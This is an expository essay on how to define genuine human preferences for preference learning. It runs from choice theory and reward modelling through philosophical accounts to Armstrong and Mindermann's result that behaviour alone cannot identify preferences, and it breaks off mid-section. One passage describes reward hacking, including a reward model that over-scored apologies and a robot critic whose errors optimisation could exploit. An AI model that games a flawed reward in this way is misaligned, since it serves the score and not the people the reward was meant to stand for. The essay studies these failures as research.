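# How to specify human preferences so that a learned model captures only genuine ones

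## What it means for a model to capture only genuine preferences

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do or say. Route planners and chatbots depend on it. Any such system needs a definition of a preference, because it must treat only some facts about a person as evidence of what she wants. The usual definition starts from a person's ranking of one option, or one state of the world, above another. A genuine preference is one the person really has, though philosophers disagree about what that means. Slips, habits, effects of a question's wording and answers that reflect no real view can look just like preferences. A spurious case is anything that satisfies a definition of preference without being a genuine one. The problem is to find a definition, and a way of training a system on it, that excludes spurious cases without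 losing genuine preferences.

Engineers turned to learning preferences because they often cannot write the goal down themselves. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) contrast chess, where a programmer can award 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with cleaning a table, which has no obvious scoring rule. Writing is also hard to score. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a textbook chapter on training language models, Lambert presents two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Unlike the question of who is president, this one has no factual answer, so developers ask people which poem they like better.

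### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and compares one item with another. Logicians usually start from weak preference, "at least as good as". A person who finds tea at least as good as coffee, but not coffee at least as good as tea, strictly prefers tea. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent.

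Decision theorists commonly impose two conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if she finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then she finds tea at least as good as water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that both conditions are contentious. People violate completeness all the time, often without harm. For example, someone who can take one of five objects and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Some comparisons remain unsettled even after further thought. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

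The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. A counterexample to transitivity is a coffee drinker with a row of a thousand cups, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, but it is hard to fault because it results from the normal limits of taste.

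If both conditions hold over a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the preferences by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. One such function gives each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Tea then gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1. The numbers 90, 7 and 0 would work equally well, because only their order matters. The gaps between the numbers mean something only with further evidence. The standard method, which Frank Ramsey began in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, gets that evidence from preferences between gambles.

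### States, actions, policies and rewards

A utility function over outcomes suits a single choice. To describe behaviour over time, researchers use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing at a bus stop in the rain. An action is something the agent can do there, such as riding or walking. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, such as riding when it rains and walking when it is dry, or gives the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, such as −5 for walking in the rain, −2 for paying the fare, and 0 for walking in the dry. The value of a course of action is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less.

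With those numbers, the best policy is the one just quoted, and reinforcement learning would find it. But the policy only describes what the commuter does. Preference learning aims to recover the reward function, which is a claim about why she does it.

### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain somebody's observed behaviour. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the recommended routes were 16 to 24 per cent better on the engineers' measure of quality. Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage over plain imitation because a reward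 function can guide behaviour in situations nobody has demonstrated.

Reward modelling starts from comparisons between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was, and one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Developers gather many such pairs and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for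 straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

In that comparison, the second answer was more up to date, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the click does not show which of these the person cared about. The method assumes that the click reflects a stable preference, which Lambert doubts because people's preferences drift, even while they are labelling examples.

### From scores to choices

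Both methods need a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice from the chooser's reward function. People do not pick the same thing every time, so a rule on which they always take the best option would fail at the first exception. The usual rule is the softmax:

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / [exp(β·r(a₁)) + … + exp(β·r(aₙ))]

Here r(a) is the score of option a, and the sum in the denominator runs over all n options. In a task with many steps, r(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after choosing a. The parameter β controls how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

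*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) brings the two methods under this one rule by treating each kind of evidence as a choice from a set. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses from all the ways of doing it, while someone who compares two answers chooses from a set of two. With two options and β = 1 the softmax becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

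P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of three points raises it to about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*.

In training, the developers start from known choices and search for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below, so training raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

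Rawat and Rust show that the two fields interpret the randomness in choices differently. Economists generally assume that a person who departs from the option the model ranks highest still chose what was best for her, given something the observer could not see. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the same departures as errors. The probabilities can have the same form under both interpretations, even though an unexpected choice reflects a real preference under the first and a mistake under the second.

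### Two kinds of error

A definition of preference is a classifier that sorts facts about a person into those that count as her preferences and those that do not. Like any classifier, it can miss real cases or admit spurious ones. "People prefer whatever they choose" misses few of the preferences that show up in choices, but it also counts a passenger who pressed the wrong button in the lift as having preferred that button. "People prefer what they have stated after careful thought" excludes that mistake, but misses everything that people want and have never had occasion to say. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has aimed at a concept so constrained that only preferences can fit it.

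Of the two errors, overrating a bad option usually does more harm than underrating a good one, because the system looks for whatever scores highest and acts on it. If it only sorted options, the two errors would matter about equally. Suppose a chatbot can give a thousand answers to a question, and 999 of them are worth 5 to the person who asked and one is worth nothing. If the reward model scores the good answers correctly but gives the bad one a 9, its average error is less than a hundredth of a point, yet a search for the highest score returns the bad answer every time. If instead all thousand are worth 5 and the model wrongly gives one of them −4, the search returns one of the others and nobody loses anything.

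Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because optimisation moves towards answers whose predicted value exceeds their true value. It may also reach kinds of answers that the comparisons never included. Researchers call the result reward hacking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested whether errors among the best answers matter more than errors among the worst by reversing a correct reward function's ranking of one group or the other. With the best answers reversed, performance could look acceptable while the system stayed close to its starting point, but it collapsed as optimisation continued. Errors among the worst answers did far less damage.

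The asymmetry has limits. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified form of training that scoring an answer too low usually does little harm unless it is the best answer, and that scoring one too high does little harm if the system hardly ever produces it. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help by stopping training from getting stuck on it.

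*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, a flaw that a chatbot in training can exploit. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) found a reward model whose good overall accuracy hid one class of mistake. Optimising against that model could make the robot succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

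Missing a genuine preference is still unsafe. If a cleaning robot's designers overlook that the owner minds scratches on the table, fast, rough cleaning gets too high a score. A search for high-scoring actions favors overrated ones, whether the overrating comes from omitting a genuine preference or including a false one.

### Mara

These difficulties can occur together. Suppose Mara says she wants to stop smoking. She buys cigarettes at a shop on most mornings, but on some days she takes a longer street to avoid it.

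She is not unusual. According to the CDC's *Adult Smoking Cessation*, 67.7 per cent of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3 per cent tried, but only 8.8 per cent succeeded.

Suppose Mara buys on eight mornings out of ten. The two-option formula then puts buying about 1.4 points above not buying and treats the other two mornings as noise. A reward model trained on her answers to questions would probably rank the two options the opposite way. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) discuss a similar person, who smokes every day but wishes to quit, and warn that a model could predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values. They also describe an agent who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café because the short one passes a doughnut shop. That detour looks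 like a precaution against temptation. Mara's may be one too, or she may just like the longer street on a fine day.

Mara's purchases may be a habit, and what she says may be her actual preference. But she may also be saying what smokers have learned to say when asked, in which case her purchases are a better guide to what she prefers.

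## What makes a preference genuine

Mara's purchases and her words suggest different preferences. Deciding which of them expresses a preference requires a view of what a preference is. Economists have mostly looked to choices, and philosophers to something behind them, such as a judgement, an endorsement or how the preference formed. Several of these philosophers were asking a related question, what is good for a person, and answered that it is the satisfaction of the right preferences. Their tests can still define genuine preference, but a test designed to find what would be good for Mara may misidentify what she wants.

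### What people choose

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preferences by choices, with no reference to the mind. Under the simplest such definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. She strictly prefers X if she also never chooses Y when X is available.

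The main attraction of defining preferences by choices is that anybody can check a claim about choices. A baker can find out whether customers will pay more for rye without a theory of what goes on in their heads. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer still hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes.

The definition gives the wrong result for a polite dinner guest. Erna can take the last piece of fruit in the basket, an apple, or take nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket also held an orange, she would take the apple. Under the definition, her first choice implies that taking nothing is at least as good as the apple, and her second implies the reverse, so she is indifferent between them. In fact, she would like the apple but doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit.

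If someone takes an apple from a full bowl but declines the last one, an economist can make the two choices consistent by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. But there is no natural point at which to stop adding such distinctions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, warn that if the description of each option includes every feature of the situation, each option is available in only one situation. Past choices then give no guidance about the next choice.

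Mara has the same two options every morning and doesn't always choose the same one, so she too counts as indifferent under the strict definition, which is odd if she is someone who may be planning her walk around a shop. A choice model such as the softmax avoids this result because it is fitted to how often she chooses each option, but it implies that she prefers to buy.

### What people judge to be better

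Most economists did not fully follow Samuelson, and kept thinking of preferences as something in the mind that explains choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has stated this idea most carefully. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out his definition and then criticises it. Under this definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. Hausman calls this a total subjective comparative evaluation. "Total" means that manners, morals and money all count alongside taste, so if Erna leaves the last apple out of politeness, she has an ordinary preference for leaving it.

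The best argument for treating preferences as mental states is that choices also depend on beliefs. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mixes petrol with tonic because he believes the petrol is gin. His choice doesn't show that he prefers petrol. People also have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery.

The philosopher Erik Angner doubts that economics needs such a definition. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), he argues that Hausman has described a useful model of the theory, not what economists must mean by the word. A more pressing problem for anyone trying to learn preferences is that a ranking can pass Hausman's test and still rest on a false belief. Suppose Jill thinks hard about two brands of cigarette and ranks one higher because she believes its filter makes it harmless. Hausman accepts that her preference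 is both genuine and mistaken. A system that satisfied it would give her something she would refuse if she knew the facts.

If Mara has thought the matter through and ranks stopping above smoking, then by Hausman's definition she prefers to stop. Her purchases are then lapses, and Hausman lists addiction and weakness of will among the flaws that can distort people's decisions. But few people have thought everything through, and someone who has only said "I should really stop" may have no such ranking yet.

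### What people would want if they knew more

Some accounts define genuine preferences as those a person would have if their false beliefs were corrected. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as those he would have if he "had all the relevant factual information", reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which exposes a person repeatedly and vividly to the relevant facts. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this process.

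In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual, uninformed person, rather than for itself. The two can differ because a lost traveller needs a map, but a fully informed version of him would already know the way. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so if he understood his condition he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

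The case for correcting preferences in this way is that people do it themselves. The man with the petrol would put down the glass if someone told him what was in it, and he would not feel overruled.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, collects the main objections to requiring that the correction be complete. Don Loeb doubts that the wishes of a fully corrected self, so different from the actual person, could bear on that person's good. Connie Rosati doubts that the person would recognise that self's authority. David Sobel thinks that no single perspective could take in all the relevant lives. In one of his cases, part of the experience of living an Amish life is not knowing what the alternatives are like, so an adviser who had sampled every life could not have that experience and keep the rest of his knowledge.

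Fumagalli drops the requirement of complete information and defends a weaker standard, which counts the preferences a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement. This standard is easier to apply, because an interviewer can correct a person's error and ask again, but can't interview a version of that person who knows everything. How much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice, so somebody has to decide when a person knows enough.

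Mara may have few false beliefs to correct, since she has read the warnings on the packet. She may overestimate how long cravings last, or underestimate how much treatment improves her chances, and correcting either mistake might strengthen her wish to stop. But she would still have to decide how much a calm half-hour every morning is worth against a risk of illness in thirty years.

### What people want to want

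Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes ordinary desires, such as a desire for a drug, from desires about those desires. Frankfurt was most interested in wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and he sides with the second desire. When he takes the drug, a craving he does not regard as his own has overpowered him. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy with it. Read as a definition, this makes a preference genuine if the person, on reflection, wants it to govern what she does.

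This definition distinguishes the two addicts, whom the earlier ones would have trouble separating because both take the drug every day and both may know all the facts about it. It also fits Mara better than the earlier definitions do. If she wishes the craving would go away, her preference is to stop, however often she buys.

But a wish about one's own desires can itself be spurious. A man whose family taught him that homosexuality is shameful may wish more than anything that he did not desire other men. By the test of endorsement, that wish is genuine and his attraction is spurious. Many people who have been in his position would later say the reverse. Mara's wish to be rid of her craving might likewise come from embarrassment in front of colleagues who don't smoke.

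Gary Watson raised the general objection in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so if the original needs endorsing, the desire about it does too. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively. Bernheim and Rangel meet the same regress when they consider letting people choose between their own choices. Suppose someone would take x on the day but would pick y the day before. Any choice between those two choices must be made at least a day ahead, like the choice of y, so it can't provide a neutral test of whether choosing in advance is better. Stuart Armstrong calls desires about desires meta-preferences and includes them in his method for piecing together what a person wants.

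### How the preference came about

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster modeled his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) on this story. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but Elster objects that he lost the desire only because he could not satisfy it, and without noticing the process. Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which a person sees that something is out of reach and trains herself to want other things. On this view, a preference is genuine only if it formed in an acceptable way, which rules out unnoticed adjustment to a lack of options.

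Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think it could be different. Women in that position might rank their options calmly and, if asked, endorse the ranking. Information might help, but only because it came with the thought that they were entitled to more. A system trained on their answers from before the programme would have given clean water little weight among their preferences.

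Nussbaum grants that much of healthy growing up works like the fox's change of mind. Children who want to fly like birds drop the idea after a while and are probably better off for it, and nobody supposes that they still genuinely prefer to fly. So we can't tell whether a preference is genuine from its history unless we also have a view about which losses are acceptable. Nussbaum supplies one with a list of things every person should be able to do and be, including living in good health. The list lets her explain why lacking clean water matters and being unable to fly doesn't. But a designer who adopts it is relying mostly on the list to judge preferences, and no longer looking only at what the person prefers.

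Mara smokes but wants to stop. Her liking for cigarettes may have begun at fifteen among friends who smoked, then been reinforced by nicotine. Her wish to stop may owe as much to outside influences, such as rising prices and public campaigns. A strict test of where preferences come from could disqualify both. The test is more useful when she changes her account of what she wants. If she says after her sixth failed attempt that she never much wanted to stop, there is good reason to suspect that she is disowning the wish because she couldn't fulfil it, like the fox in Aesop's fable who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them.

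### Dropping the suspect choices

Behavioural welfare economists try to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict, while still using those choices as evidence. In the most exact proposal, Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If her choices between the two conflict, they leave x and y unranked.

Their illustration has three options, which might be an apple (a), a sandwich (b) and a cake (c). Offered two at a time, someone chooses the apple over the sandwich, the sandwich over the cake, and the cake over the apple. Offered all three, she chooses the apple.

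| Available | Chosen |
|---|---|
| apple, sandwich | apple |
| sandwich, cake | sandwich |
| apple, cake | cake |
| apple, sandwich, cake | apple |

When offered two foods at a time, she chose the apple over the sandwich, the sandwich over the cake, and the cake over the apple, so Samuelson's approach would get no usable ranking from these choices. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the apple above the sandwich because she never took the sandwich when the apple was available. It ranks the sandwich above the cake because she never took the cake when the sandwich was available. It doesn't rank the apple against the cake, because she took the cake when offered only those two and the apple when offered all three.

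The rule cannot produce a circle if her choice from the full set is on record. If the apple ranked above the sandwich, the sandwich above the cake and the cake above the apple, each would have something above it. She could then not have chosen any of the three from the full set, which contradicts the record that she chose one.

Bernheim and Rangel then allow an economist to discard choices made under suspect conditions, where the person misperceived what was on offer, perhaps because she was distracted, forgot something or misjudged what would follow. Their standard example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps off the kerb in front of a car coming from the right. He knows which side the British drive on but wasn't paying attention to it, and his behaviour at other times shows that he would rather not be hit. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions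 that conflicts with choices made under conditions that are not suspect.

Suppose the person misread a label when she took the cake over the apple. Without that choice, she never takes the cake when an apple is available, and the ranking is complete: apple, sandwich, cake. If the economist instead discards the choice from all three, perhaps because so many options confused her, only the circle remains. The same four choices give a full ranking or a useless one depending on which one the economist discards, so discarding a choice requires good grounds.

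Bernheim and Rangel use evidence other than the choices themselves to decide which choices to set aside. They would check whether the room was too dark to read in, give the person a simple test of understanding, or even use a brain scan. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They would set aside choices made near those cues and rely on choices made elsewhere, such as attempts to limit one's own later options.

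Suppose Mara would leave her bank card at home if she could arrange it the evening before, but buys cigarettes the next morning once she is outside the shop. If both choices count, neither smoking nor stopping ranks above the other. If neuroscience gives us reason to distrust the choice she makes at the sight of the shop, only the evening choice counts, and stopping ranks above smoking. This argument depends on the neuroscience being right. Bernheim and Rangel describe an opposing view, that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Someone who held that view would discard the evening choice and keep the morning one, and Bernheim and Rangel concede that patterns of choice alone cannot resolve the disagreement.

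### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues think that much of behavioural welfare economics relies on a mistaken view of people. In the general method they call preference purification, economists treat inconsistent choices as errors, then reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this works only if each person already has a consistent set of underlying preferences. That amounts to imagining a perfectly rational agent inside every human being, surrounded by a shell of faulty psychology. Nobody has given any evidence that this inner agent exists or explained how it reasons.

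When people's preferences vary with circumstances, it can be hard to say what the error is. In a well-known experiment, one group of students said they would take a median of $3.12 instead of a coffee mug. Another group, who were given a mug first, would sell it for a median of $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it does not show that either price is wrong. In another experiment, office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to ask for something unhealthy if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were hungry. Hunger may explain why their answers differed, but it does not tell us which snack is the right one.

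"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. It then describes SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If Joe's inconsistency came from defects in his reasoning, SuperReasoner would be free of it. But SuperReasoner, sharing Joe's feelings, is also drawn to whatever is at the front. He knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, and perhaps nothing he knows makes one better than the other overall. In that case he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front. To be consistent, he would have to invent a fixed preference, and there is no sense in which Joe had that preference all along.

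They accept that some choices are mistakes. An economist can safely call it an error when a household buys electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff, because the household is getting the same electricity for more money. A choice between cake and fruit is harder to judge this way because the two have no such common measure.

Hausman argues that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to him, that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Fumagalli develops the defence by arguing that calling a preference informed and consistent describes the preference and how it fits with others, but implies nothing about the psychological process that produced it. Similarly, one can check that a column of figures adds up without supposing that a perfect accountant wrote it. Fumagalli also points out that Bernheim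 and Rangel never define a mistake as a departure from hidden preferences. Bernheim, who no longer agrees with everything in the joint work, accepts that people often combine the different aspects of an experience only when they have to choose.

The defence works for partial rankings. Suppose for simplicity that the two prices for the mug came from one person. However the question is worded, she prefers the mug to any sum below $3.12 and any sum above $7.12 to the mug. Between those figures her answer depends on the wording, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves mug and money unranked. This partial ranking is informative, and it doesn't assume an inner agent. The objection still holds against anyone who wants a single price. That includes the designers of a reward model, who need a score even in the range where SuperReasoner would have no answer.

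### Reasons before rankings

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the problem begins with treating preferences as basic. Most work on getting AI systems to do what people want assumes that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, and that a system should satisfy one person's preferences or some aggregate of many people's. They reject all three assumptions. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of preferences leaves out the content of those values. For example, two people can both rank a quiet job above a well-paid one, the first out of devotion to her children and the second out of fear of failing. They would rank a quiet job that took them away from home differently, and no one could have predicted that from their original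 ranking.

Robert Nozick similarly wrote that reasons do not come with weights attached, and that the process of deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". Until someone decides, there may be no fact about how much each reason counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a single reward function suits only narrow tasks, where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For other tasks, they suggest representations that allow gaps in people's preferences, such as a range of values instead of a single number, and models that learn the concepts people use to evaluate things, such as what counts as kind or fair. They propose aligning a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate, instead of with the user's preferences.

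Asking for reasons would help with Mara. If she smokes for the ten minutes of company outside the office, a system with that information could help her find company elsewhere. A ranking of smoking against stopping wouldn't reveal that option. But people can be wrong about their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research according to which people often form an overall liking first, out of habit or immediate feeling, and supply the reasons afterwards. Mara might say "company" because it sounds better than "nicotine". Reasons give a designer more information than preferences alone, but the designer still has to tell which reasons are genuine.

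### Hard choices

A preference can be missing for different reasons. A person may have a complete ranking that she has not yet worked out, which more thought or information will uncover. Her ranking may instead be incomplete in a way she could resolve in several directions, with nothing about her determining which one she will arrive at. Or she may be unable to complete it at all, as when she cannot rank the pyramids against the panda.

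Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) explains what is happening when a choice stays hard after all the thinking is over. It considers a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. If they tasted equally good, any improvement to the tea should make it better than the coffee. Yet she may like a slightly more fragrant tea better than the original and still not find it better than the coffee, in which case the original cups were not equally good.

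Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because there is little she could be missing about how the two drinks taste to her. Chang concludes that the coffee and the tea are on a par, which is a way for two things to compare other than "better", "worse" or "equally good". John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that in such cases it is indeterminate whether it applies. On both views, she has no ranking for an observer to discover, and she has not made a mistake.

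In later work, Chang argues that people settle hard choices by committing themselves to an option. Someone torn between a career in law and one in philosophy can commit to one of them and thereby give herself a new reason for it. Her preference is genuine from then on, but it did not exist before she committed.

Mara's choice may be of this kind. Suppose she has thought carefully about her health, her mornings and the people she smokes with, and finds neither smoking nor stopping better overall. If she were indifferent, twenty cents off a packet would be enough to make her choose smoking, but she would find it absurd to decide on that basis. A system that fitted a score to each option would still give the two nearly equal scores, and if it chose the higher one, the discount would determine the result. If she then decided to stop, her later choices would be good evidence of her new preference,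 but not of what she preferred when she was first asked.

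## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Collecting more data on behaviour does not let a designer avoid the dispute over what makes a preference genuine. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even perfect data on Mara's behaviour would fit every possible account of what she wants, and that choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem.

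### Planners and decompositions

What people do depends both on what they want and on how they go about getting it. A planner is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their reasoning, biases and lapses. Formally, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). A perfect planner returns the policy that collects the most reward, and a flawed one may return a worse policy.

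Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the observer knows the person's whole policy, π, even for states that never come up, which is more than anyone could really know. He can already predict her perfectly, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. The policy also covers what she would say, since speech is behaviour too, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*.

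A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π, so that a person with that planner and that reward function would do exactly what this person does. Each compatible pair is a decomposition of her policy. The observer has to choose one of them, and he knows nothing about her planner except what her behaviour reveals. (Some ambiguity can remain even when he knows the planner, as Rawat and Rust explain.)

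### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. If π is Mara's actual behaviour, this planner returns it whether the reward function is for smoking, for quitting or for collecting stamps, so her behaviour rules out no reward function.

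This may look like a cheat, because surely nobody plans without regard to what she wants. But that is a claim about how people plan, and Mara's behaviour cannot support it, since the strange planner predicts her behaviour perfectly. The same gap appears in a statistical treatment. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer needs the probability of the policy given that reward function:

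P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners and can't be computed without P(p), the probability assigned to each planner before observing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### Four readings of Mara

Suppose Mara walks past the shop and buys cigarettes on ordinary mornings, which are eight out of ten. On the other two, after a night of coughing, she takes the longer street and buys none. The table shows four decompositions of this policy, all of which give the longer street a score of 0.

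| Reading | Score for buying on an ordinary morning | Score for buying after a night of coughing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | 1 | −1 | Takes the action with the higher score |
| Struggling quitter | −1 | −1 | Adds 2 to the score for buying when the craving is strong, as it is on ordinary mornings, then takes the action with the higher score |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Buys on ordinary mornings and takes the longer street after coughing, whatever the scores |
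| Self-saboteur | −1 | 1 | Takes the action with the lower score |

The contented smoker enjoys a cigarette unless her throat is sore, and she plans well. The struggling quitter would rather not smoke on any morning, but on ordinary mornings craving raises the value she puts on buying from −1 to 1, and she gives in. The woman with no preferences follows a routine. The self-saboteur wants the opposite of what the contented smoker wants and reliably picks the worse option. On an ordinary morning she buys, though she values buying at −1 and the longer street at 0. After a night of coughing she takes the longer street, though she still values it at 0 and now values buying at 1.

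All four readings predict the same acts every morning, but how an assistant should help Mara depends on which is true. If she is a contented smoker, it should have a packet ready on ordinary mornings. If she is a struggling quitter, it should help her stay away from the shop. If she has no preferences, nothing it does will matter to her. If she is a self-saboteur, it should hide her cigarettes on ordinary mornings and offer her one when she is coughing.

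Observing more of Mara's behaviour does not settle whether she is a struggling quitter or a contented smoker. Suppose she leaves her bank card at home one evening and tells a friend that she wants to stop smoking. Both actions fit a struggling quitter, but they also fit a contented smoker whose reward function assigns value to leaving the card behind and to telling friends what they like to hear.

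### The cost of not knowing

Armstrong and Mindermann rule out the possibility that the assistant could find a course of action that is reasonably good under every reading, which would have made it less important to know which reading is right. They use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that cannot trust the reward they observe. In one example, a robot observes a high reward when it stands in the shower. If that reward is corrupt, the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes, but for all it knows, the reward for baking cakes is the corrupt one.

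The result concerns regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent could have collected and the reward it did collect. Whatever policy π the assistant follows, there is some reward function R for which

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The assistant's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Let G be the widest gap between the best and worst policies under any single reward function. If the assistant's policy falls in the lower half of that gap, its regret under that reward function is at least G/2. If it falls in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so the assistant's regret under the reversed rewards is at least G/2.

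Suppose the assistant decides on each of ten days whether to leave a packet on Mara's table. Each packet is worth 1 to her if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. If the assistant always leaves one or never does, its regret is either 0 or 10, depending on whether she wants the packets. If it leaves one every other day, its regret is 5 either way, and no schedule has a lower worst-case regret.

This bound treats the self-saboteur as a possibility like any other. An assistant that assumes she is unlikely can do much better on average, but that is an assumption about Mara's planner.

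### Why simplicity does not help

Theorems of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, usually pose little problem once simpler hypotheses get more weight. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 could continue in any way, but most people would bet on 0 next because the rule "alternate" is so short. Similarly, a special reward for leaving her bank card at home seems like a needless complication that Occam's razor should remove from a model of Mara's preferences.

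Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating digits have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain them all. A common way to apply Occam's razor is to give each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

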